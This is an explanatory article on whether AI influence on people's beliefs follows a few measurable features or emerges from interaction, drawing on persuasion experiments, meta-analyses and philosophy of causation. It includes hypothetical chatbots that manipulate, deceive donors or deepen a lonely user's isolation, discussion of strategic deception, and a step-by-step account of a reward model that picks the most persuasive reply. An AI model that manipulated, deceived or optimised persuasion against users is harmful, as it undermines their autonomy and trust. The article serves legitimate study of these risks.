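# Is AI influence on people's beliefs structured and detectable, or emergent?

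## What AI influence is and how it is measured

AI influence is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions that an AI system causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Most research on it concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, which hold written conversations with people. In experiments, these conversations have changed people's opinions on public policy and increased the amount they give to charity.

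One view is that AI influence depends on a few features that an experimenter can name and change one at a time. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists several candidates: whether the system can reply to the person or only delivers a message, how large the model is, what instructions it has, whether people know that an AI wrote the text, and how closely the text fits the individual reader. The other view is that influence arises unplanned from training, the setting, and the exchange between a particular person and the AI, so no list of features accounts for it.

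Which of these views is correct determines what kind of safety testing can work. If influence runs through known features, a developer can look for them before releasing a model and keep looking for them in conversations afterwards. Otherwise, the developer can only measure the effect on people, which is slow and expensive. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ranks the available methods by cost. The cheapest is checking whether a model refuses a request to influence someone, followed by simulating conversations in which software plays the user. The more expensive methods are having experts try to provoke bad behaviour, studying real chat logs, and running randomised experiments with human participants. Developers and researchers mostly use the two cheapest. Gausen argues that these can detect persuasive text but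 cannot measure its effect, which depends on who the user is, how long the contact lasts and where it takes place. This is a strong case for experiments on people, but it does not settle whether influence is structured or emergent, because identifiable features of the user and the setting may also predict the effect.

### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train the model to predict text across hundreds of billions of words or more, including advertisements, speeches, and good and bad arguments. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers then shape how it behaves in conversation through post-training. They show it examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people or other programs rate highly. Finally,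 the company or researcher that deploys the model writes a system prompt, a set of instructions for the whole conversation that the model receives before it begins and the user usually can't see. For example, a bank might instruct its chatbot to answer questions about accounts and avoid politics.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) name three sources of a language model's persuasive text: examples in the original training text, rewards during later training, and instructions within the conversation, such as a request to persuade someone to donate. Instructions are easier to inspect than what the model learned from its training text, because a researcher can read a system prompt and swap one instruction for another, but there is no written record of what the model learned from billions of sentences.

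### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is influence exerted by an attempt to change a belief, attitude or action. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning, and deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief. A charity's chatbot can illustrate all four terms:

- **Influence:** a visitor asks what the charity does, reads a neutral summary, and comes away thinking better of foreign aid, although nobody set out to change that opinion.
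- **Persuasion:** the charity instructs the chatbot to ask for money, and it explains how many vaccines £10 buys.
- **Manipulation:** the chatbot tells a hesitant visitor that a decent person would not need time to think.
- **Deception:** the chatbot claims that a sponsor will double every gift made today, when no sponsor exists.

The word "attempt" is hard to apply to language models because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether they have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen describe one way around this, which is to define intent by a system's behaviour or training. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that mislead selectively, when instructions or rewards favour it. They also use "deception" in a looser sense that covers a chatbot leaving a reader with a false belief by getting a fact wrong, though they concede that "misleading output" might be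 a better name for this.

The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is disputed even when humans influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has counterexamples. An influential version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence, which leaves out nagging and guilt trips, although people commonly call these manipulative. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking, which work on the emotions but strike few people as manipulative. Nagging also doesn't fit the trickery definition, and a person can manipulate someone with a lie without applying pressure.

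In practice the two also occur together. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Jones and Bergen describe a harder case, an advocate who states only true facts but selects the ones that help their case. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a clearer test for deception, under which a system deceives if it does not operate as though the claim it promotes were true. This test requires no access to the system's inner states, but it does not settle how to classify the coach's shaming or the advocate's selection of facts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and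 reject, while El-Sayed and colleagues, like most experimental work, use it for both kinds of influence. Two studies that count manipulative messages may therefore be counting different things. An experiment that measures whether people change their minds avoids this problem because it does not require researchers to judge the method of influence.

### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned either to a conversation with an AI that argues for the statement or to a control, often a chat about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and everything else, so a difference between their final ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation. Researchers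 call the average difference the treatment effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for instance, compares each set of persuasive instructions with a control group in this way.

Suppose 400 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Two groups of 200 both start at an average of 50. Afterwards the AI group averages 58 and the control group 51, so the treatment effect is 58 − 51 = 7 points. Subtracting the control group's average removes its one-point drift, which might come just from answering the same question twice.

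Researchers usually call these units percentage points. A move from 50 to 57 is a rise of 7 percentage points, but of 14 per cent. An average shift of 7 points doesn't necessarily mean that seven people in a hundred changed sides, because the average is the same whether everybody moves by 7 points or one person in ten moves by 70 and the rest don't move. Simon reports an average shift of around 10 points in the *Levers* experiment and compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

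The standard deviation describes how widely answers spread around their average. If it is 25 points in both groups, the 7-point effect is 7 ÷ 25 = 0.28 standard deviations. This conversion lets researchers compare the experiment with one that used a five-point scale.

A different 400 people would have produced a slightly different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is √(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 points, so the 95 per cent interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or from 2.1 to 11.9. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. The interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the result, but the effect could still be small or large. Recruiting more people narrows the interval. So does measuring each person's change from their first rating,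 because these changes vary less between people than the opinions themselves do. If the changes have a standard deviation of only 15 points, the interval runs from 4.1 to 9.9.

However large the sample, this method measures the conversation's average effect on the group and cannot show whether any one participant would have changed their mind anyway.

### How large the effects are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments comparing six commercial AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, and software assigned them in real time to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat about a non-political topic. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A typical persuasive conversation lasted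 14 minutes.

The human persuaders included people with proven skill or long experience. Some of the lay persuaders had been selected through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

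| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against neutral chat, in points (95% interval) | Lead of the AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
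| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI models moved attitudes by about 13 points. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. In that comparison, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all.

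Limiting the AI's speed and reply length had a larger effect. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, so information density is a leading candidate explanation.

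In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI, with a canvasser, or with a chatbot about a neutral subject. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) and the AI by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0).

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The setting was also favourable for a chatbot, because participants had agreed to a paid text conversation with a stranger and the models were instructed to use the strategy that earlier research had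 found most effective. Simon argues that outside such studies the hard part is getting someone's attention. These results show how far a conversation can move people who stay for it, not how much it would affect a population.

Earlier results were less dramatic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared AI and human persuaders. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled difference was 0.02 (−0.048 to 0.093), so AI and humans were about equally persuasive. The age of the evidence accounts for some of the contrast with the 2026 results. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written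 message rather than a conversation.

The average also depends on which studies are included. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search the literature on a similar question and found an average of 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) across eight studies. One of the eight measured which messages people preferred, and the lead author of the 2025 analysis judged that study irrelevant. The system's question also allowed comparisons with messages that were not necessarily written by humans, so the two averages measure slightly different things.

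Both analyses found large disagreement between studies. The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of the variation in results exceeds what chance would produce, was 76 per cent in the first analysis and 88 per cent in the second. Something other than chance makes AI more persuasive than people in some studies and less persuasive in others. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the subject matter explained these differences. None predicted the result alone, but together they explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies. This is only tentative support for the view that a few features govern influence, because the calculation fitted six coefficients to twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that so close a fit may be an artefact of having so few studies. The calculation also estimated that models of the GPT-3 generation persuade better than GPT-4,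 which is another reason for caution.

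## What "structured", "emergent" and "detectable" mean

Influence is structured when its size depends in a stable way on a few features that someone can name and change one at a time. Hölbling and colleagues calculated that three features together explained most of the variation between studies. This does not show that influence is structured, because the studies also differed in many other ways, any of which could have produced the pattern.

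### Changing one feature at a time

The philosopher Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, defines causes by what would happen in an ideal experiment. A barometer usually falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down does not bring a storm. If a random number generator set the needle, its position would no longer correlate with the weather. Woodward calls this kind of change an intervention, meaning that it alters one thing and can affect the outcome only through that thing. A relationship is causal if it holds under at least some interventions.

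Interventions are easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of patients who recover because receiving a drug encourages them, although the drug itself does nothing. To rule out such cases, an intervention must be the only thing that sets the feature, affect the outcome only through that feature, be independent of anything else that affects the outcome, and leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

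Instructions to a chatbot often break these conditions. A model told to use more facts may also write longer replies and sound more confident, and either change could be what persuades people. Similarly, in the experiment where the AI lost its lead over coached debaters, the limits set by Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI slower, briefer and less informative all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered.

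Some features, such as a reply's length and its number of factual claims, are hard to separate even in principle, because stating a fact takes words. An experimenter can compare replies of equal length, some full of claims and some full of pleasantries, but then the number of pleasantries also changes. Baumgartner and Casini raised a similar problem in 2017 about testing whether something is a working part of a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes their argument that nobody can change a whole and one of its parts independently.

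A causal relationship doesn't have to hold everywhere. Woodward's example is a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it until they stretch it too far. In *Causation in Biology* (2009), he calls a relationship stable if it still holds when background conditions change. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives an example of an unstable relationship, in which dark skin leads to illiteracy because a racist society denies dark-skinned people an education. The link is causal, but it would disappear in a society that taught everyone to read. Similarly, facts might change minds in a paid survey about transport policy but not in a family argument about vaccines. Influence counts as structured only if the relationship holds across a reasonable range of such changes, though there is no exact rule for how wide that range must be.

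Philosophers usually ask more of a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines one as things and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting point to an end point. A full explanation has to describe every step. For a persuasive chatbot, the steps might be that a person reads a claim, believes it, sees that it bears on the policy and revises their opinion. An experiment that varies only the number of claims cannot show whether people follow these steps or are persuaded because a long list makes the chatbot look like an expert. The difference matters because in the second case false claims would work as well as true ones until someone checked them. Influence can be structured without anyone knowing the steps, but researchers who know them have a better chance of predicting where the relationship will fail.

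### A simple model

The idea of structured influence can be written as an equation:

effect = baseline + sum of feature effects + interactions + remainder

The effect is the treatment effect for one kind of conversation. The baseline is the effect of a conversation with none of the listed features. Each feature adds or subtracts its own amount. An interaction is the extra amount, positive or negative, that appears only when two or more features occur together. The remainder is whatever the listed features don't explain, including chance and any causes the researchers left out.

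Suppose researchers vary whether a chatbot gives facts and whether its tone is warm or neutral. The table shows two invented sets of results, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Conversation | Additive case | Interactive case |
|---|---|---|
| No facts, neutral tone | 2 | 5 |
| No facts, warm tone | 4 | 1 |
| Facts, neutral tone | 8 | 5 |
| Facts, warm tone | 10 | 13 |

In the additive case, facts add 6 points in either tone, and warmth adds 2 points with or without facts. A researcher who had tested only the first three conversations could correctly predict the result of the fourth (2 + 6 + 2 = 10). In the interactive case, facts add nothing in a neutral tone, and warmth without facts subtracts 4 points. The same sum would give 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 for the fourth conversation, but the true figure is 13, so the interaction adds 12 points.

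A study that reported only averages could not distinguish these cases. In both columns, facts add 6 points when averaged over the two tones, and warmth adds 2 when averaged over conversations with and without facts. But the separate effects of the two features account for all the variation between the four conversations in the additive case and only 53 per cent of it in the interactive case. When causes interact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. In the interactive case, then, how much facts persuade depends on the tone.

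Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. With 400 people split evenly between the four conversations and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95 per cent interval for the average effect of facts extends 4.9 points either side of the estimate. For the interaction it extends 9.8 points, and researchers would need 1,600 people to reduce that to 4.9. Most experiments of ordinary size would miss an interaction of 5 points, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the features' effects simply add together.

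An interaction may have an ordinary explanation. Woodward describes how lactose makes the bacterium *E. coli* produce certain enzymes. A substance formed from the lactose disables a protein that was blocking production. A chatbot could similarly persuade someone by answering the one objection that stops them from agreeing. Its facts would then have a large effect on people who held that objection and almost none on everyone else.

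The interactive case is still structured, because four numbers describe it completely and a second experiment could check them. But twenty features, each present or absent, have 190 possible pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in total. If most of these had their own effects, the equation would still be true, but nobody could estimate or use it.

### Four meanings of "emergent"

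*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces the idea of emergence back to the Victorian philosopher George Henry Lewes and collects several definitions that researchers now apply to AI. In arguments about AI influence, the word has four distinct meanings:

- **Unintended:** nobody aimed at the effect. A developer rewards a study assistant for being encouraging, and students come away overconfident about their exams.
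- **Unpredicted:** nobody could forecast the effect from what they knew beforehand. A new model changes voters' minds although every smaller version barely moved them.
- **Interactive:** the effect arises between person and system over time. A user hints at a suspicion about a colleague, the chatbot takes it seriously, and the user states it more firmly in the next message.
- **Non-additive:** the effect is not the sum of separate features, as in the right-hand column of the table.

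These meanings are easy to confuse. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, the computer scientist Rylan Schaeffer says there is no evidence that the whole of a large model is greater than the sum of its parts. His claim is about additivity, but the research he was discussing was about whether abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the small ones. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) got almost no three-digit sums right, but performance jumped at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning,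 and its developers suggested that a different design might be needed. Google's PaLM, about three times as large, later beat chance without that change.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Giving credit only for perfect answers therefore makes steady progress look like a sudden ability. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six tasks, the probability small models gave to the correct answer was improving while their scores stayed close to chance. But they argued that scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps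 also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers.

Later work did not settle the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two such tests with smooth measures, including the probability given to the right answer. Performance still began to rise only after the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also claims to find sudden changes with smooth measures, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The 2024 result suggests that whether an ability can be predicted depends on which measure is used to predict it. An ability that appears unexpectedly as model size increases may be foreseeable from the model's prediction error, once someone has found the threshold.

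Measurement can create the same illusion in studies of influence. Suppose a person starts at 40 on the scale, and facts and a warm tone each add 6 points. Either feature alone leaves them at 46, still opposed, while both together bring them to 52, in favour. The effects add up on the scale, but a count of people who changed sides would show an effect only when the features are combined. A referendum campaign might reasonably prefer the count. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point about tests of ability, where the choice of score depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. Researchers who report an interaction should therefore check whether it also appears on the original scale.

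### Why emergent effects can still follow rules

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a more exact account of emergence. A large-scale pattern is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the behaviour of the parts and outside conditions, but the only way to work it out is to simulate the process step by step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells grows, throws off smaller patterns and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to discover this was to apply the rule 1,103 times.

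In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau explains that shortcuts fail because each part's behaviour depends on what its neighbours are doing, so studying a part in isolation doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere. A conversation is plausibly like this, since each reply depends on everything that came before it.

Weakly emergent systems can still follow laws. Anyone who runs the Game of Life from many random starting grids can measure how often a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid, soon appears. That frequency predicts how often gliders will appear in new random grids, but not whether one will appear in a particular grid. Bedau also describes a simulation of evolving creatures whose genes control both how they search for food and how fast they mutate. Mutation rates usually fell to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. When the researchers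 scrambled every creature's food-finding genes, mutation rates regularly rose sharply and later returned to their old level, even though the researchers could not derive the details in advance.

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that emergence also requires the large-scale pattern to have a shorter description than a full list of its details. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) similarly connects emergence with a new, often smaller description that omits details irrelevant to the system's future. On these definitions, showing that influence is emergent would partly support calling it structured, because the influence would have to have a short description. That description might apply to whole conversations rather than individual sentences.

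A traffic jam can be emergent and also structured and detectable. When one driver brakes slightly on a busy motorway, the driver behind brakes harder, and further back the cars stop. Nobody intended the jam, and it arises only from the drivers' reactions to each other. But jams become more likely as the number of cars per kilometre rises, traffic authorities can reduce them by lowering the speed limit, and roadside sensors can detect them. AI influence could likewise be unintended and arise from the interaction between chatbot and user, yet depend on a few features, such as how often the chatbot agrees with the user and how long they talk.

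Only two of the four meanings therefore conflict directly with "structured". If influence is heavily non-additive, a short list of features and interactions leaves most of it unexplained. If researchers still can't predict it after measuring the features on their list, the list is missing something important. A single surprise is much weaker evidence, because people may not have looked for the right feature yet.

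### Who can detect influence, and from what

Whether influence is detectable depends on who is looking, what data they have and how many errors they can tolerate. A user sees one conversation and imperfectly remembers what they thought before it. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a university group, may have thousands of conversations or permission to send the model test questions. The developer can also inspect the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and can give different versions of the model to randomly chosen users.

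Text shows what the model wrote, and activations may show something about how it produced that text. Changes in people's beliefs are evidence of influence itself, but only at the level of a group. A developer could know that a model shifted its users' opinions by 3 points on average without being able to identify anyone whose mind it had changed.

A detector's error rate matters most when its target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain manipulation, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. That makes 495 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. That might be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it would be a poor basis for interrupting users or punishing a company.

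Influence can be structured but undetectable to a given observer. For example, a chatbot's effect on opinion might depend reliably on the share of opposing evidence it leaves out. A user who reads only true statements would have no way to see what is missing. An auditor could find the omissions by asking the model to argue both sides and comparing the answers, but would need to know which evidence to look for.

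Influence can also be detected without anyone identifying its structure. A thermometer detects a fever without identifying the infection, and a randomised experiment can detect a change in opinion without identifying what caused it. A classifier trained on thousands of conversations might also predict which ones change minds by combining many weak clues. If it worked on new conversations, it would be a useful detector even if no one could reduce it to a short list of features.

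### The argument in five premises

The case that AI influence is both structured and detectable rests on five premises:

1. A few features account for most of the differences in effect between conversations.
2. Changing those features changes the effect.
3. The relationship holds for new outcomes, people, topics and models, and in everyday use.
4. Influence that developers did not intend also runs through such features, and developers can foresee it.
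5. The features leave readable signs, in the text or inside the model, that track the effect on people.

Premise 1 is about average effects under different conditions, so it doesn't require predicting how each individual will respond. It could be true while premise 2 was false, because a feature might accompany persuasion without causing it, as a falling barometer accompanies a storm. Premise 2 could also be true while premise 1 was false. In the interactive case in the table, changing the tone clearly changes the effect, but the separate effects of facts and tone explain only about half of the variation.

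Premise 3 is much more demanding than the first two, but a developer needs it to rely on a laboratory finding. An experiment with one model and ten British policy issues can support premises 1 and 2 for that setting without showing whether the same features govern donations, medical choices or a friendship with a chatbot. Premise 4 is needed because most experiments instruct a model to persuade, whereas most users ask for something else. The features that make deliberate persuasion work might not be the ones that change people in ordinary helpful conversations.

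Premise 5 could be false even if the first four were true. Developers would then know how to make a model less influential but could not monitor conversations for influence. If premise 5 failed only for text, the developer might still find signs of influence in the model's activations, but outside auditors would depend on the developer for access.

### The case against

Someone who rejects the argument can accept that experiments find reliable average effects but disagree about what those averages describe. If a chatbot writes, "I understand you better than your friends do," a person with a busy social life may laugh. Someone who has lost touch with their friends and talks to the chatbot every night may see even less of other people because of it. The words are identical, so they can't explain the difference. On this view, manipulation is a property of the person and the system together,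 which is why *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls it "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning one that involves two parties.

A further objection is that nobody can change the features of a real conversation one at a time. If the chatbot becomes warmer, the user may reveal more, the chatbot may then choose different facts, and the user may trust those facts more because they have already confided in it. In the interaction shown in the table, by contrast, the experimenter could still set facts and tone separately. Woodward requires the parts of a mechanism to be independently changeable, in the way that greasing a slope changes the friction on a sliding block without changing the pull of gravity. He doubts that many mechanisms proposed in psychology meet this condition, because psychologists rarely show that the boxes in their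 diagrams are separate parts. The items on a list of conversational features could also turn out not to be separate parts.

The list might also go out of date. People who have learned to recognise flattery may discount it, and a new model may behave in ways that no earlier experiment tested. Researchers could add a feature each time a prediction failed, but if every new user and model required another feature, the list would describe past results without predicting future ones.

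The point about pairs is a strong objection to detecting manipulation from the chatbot's words alone. It is a weaker objection to structure in general, because researchers can include features of the person and the relationship, such as loneliness or months of daily use, and measure how they interact with the text. The difficulty of changing features separately only partly limits experiments. An experimenter can randomly assign the system prompt before a conversation starts and measure the total effect of everything that follows, but not identify which later message was responsible.

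The opposing view therefore needs a stronger claim to defeat the first three premises, namely that the relevant combinations of person, system and history are too numerous or too changeable for any short list to capture. Influence would then resemble the Game of Life without its reliable averages, and we could learn how a new model affects people only by letting them talk to it and measuring the result.

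## Whether a few features explain how far opinions move

The first two premises are that a few features account for most of the differences in effect between conversations, and that changing those features changes the effect. The broadest test of both is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published in *Science*. In three experiments, they collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions before and after talking with an AI. The 19 models ranged from ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

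Software randomly chose the model, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it received information about the participant, and which of eight prompts it followed. Six prompts each gave the model one strategy: present plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, show that other people agreed, use the methods of parliamentary debate, or draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing). Another described all six strategies for the model to choose from, and a basic prompt contained only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

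The table shows how much each change added to the average shift in opinion. Open models are those that anyone can download and retrain.

| Change | Added effect, in points (95% interval where reported) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 10.6 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
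| Information about the participant | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 |
| Prompt to use facts instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 | 6.1 |

The information prompt produced an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. This may be because models carry them out badly or because participants find an AI's empathy unconvincing, so the techniques may still work well when people use them. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

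The figure for computation is less certain than the others because the researchers compared models that differed in more than size. When they gave open models the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.83 more points (1.42 to 2.25). Among commercial models, which developers train in different and mostly secret ways, the figure was 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85). A larger model probably persuades better if everything else is equal, but the products people use usually differ in other ways too.

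### How the reward model chose replies

A reward model is a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The *Levers* researchers built and used theirs in four steps:

1. They gathered 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone whose opinion they had measured before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
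3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and 20 in the last of the three experiments.
4. The reward model scored each candidate, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose a participant objects that a charge for driving into the city would hurt nurses on night shifts. One candidate reply might describe cleaner air, another tell a story about a cyclist, and a third point out that night-time journeys are free. If the reward model predicts shifts of 5, 6 and 9 points respectively, the participant sees the third. Their answer then becomes part of the reward model's input at the next turn.

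This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar, so choosing among them made less difference. The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

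The reward model learned from examples which replies tend to come before a change of mind. Its success shows that influence is partly predictable from the text. But the model contains no list of features, so it doesn't show which properties of the text matter.

### What the number of claims explains

The researchers proposed information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation, as an explanation for how far opinions move. They had GPT-4o count the claims, and it found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts had a correlation of 0.87 (the maximum is 1) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

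Prompts that produced more claims also shifted opinions more, by 0.30 points per extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77 (interval 0.09 to 0.99) in the accepted version of *Levers* and 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99) in the preprint. The intervals are wide because there were only eight prompts to compare, so persuasion might follow the number of claims almost exactly or only loosely.

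A broader analysis covered every condition, meaning every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports that roughly half of the "explainable variation" came down to information density, and the word "explainable" matters. The researchers compared three ways of predicting a participant's final opinion:

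- **Baseline:** the participant's starting opinion and which experiment they took part in.
- **Claims:** the same information, plus the number of claims expected in their condition.
- **Upper limit:** all of this, plus the best prediction of the condition's effect from all its features.

Adding the number of claims gave 44 per cent of the possible improvement from the baseline to the upper limit, and 75 per cent among commercial models alone.

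These are shares of the variation between conditions, which is much smaller than the variation between people. For example, if the effects of the conditions have a standard deviation of 2 points and individual changes in opinion have one of 15, the condition accounts for 2² ÷ 15² = 1.8 per cent of the variation between people, because variation is measured by the square of the standard deviation. The number of claims would account for 44 per cent of that, or 0.8 per cent. A developer could use such a result to judge which of two models persuades more, but not to identify whose mind a particular conversation changed.

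Differences between conditions are still the right kind of evidence for premise 1. One feature explains most of the differences among commercial models. Across all models it explains less than half, and nobody has shown that a few other nameable features explain the rest. The upper limit counts the model's identity as a feature, but knowing that a model was Grok-3 doesn't explain why it moved opinions as far as it did.

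The researchers also tested whether effects repeat. They trained a program to predict persuasion from the conditions and had it select 500 conversations that were not in its training data. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall, and the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 overall. But the training data included other conversations held under similar conditions, so the test shows that a combination of features has a fairly stable effect, not that anyone could predict the effect of a new model.

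Some of the features interact. The information prompt increased persuasion more in GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the effects of model and prompt are not additive. But the prompt also increased the number of claims more in the first two models. The March version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Much of the interaction may disappear if researchers describe conversations by their number of claims instead of by their prompts.

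The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. In open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Early claims may persuade more than later ones, so an extra claim would have a larger effect for a model that made few to begin with. If not, the reward model was selecting for something that the number of claims doesn't measure.

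### Differences between people

If different people needed very different arguments, a model that knew more about its reader should persuade much better. The *Levers* researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In later experiments they added details such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and also used this information in training. No method increased persuasion by more than one point. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a separate study in which customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. Conversations also had no advantage over single messages in that study, though they did in *Levers*.

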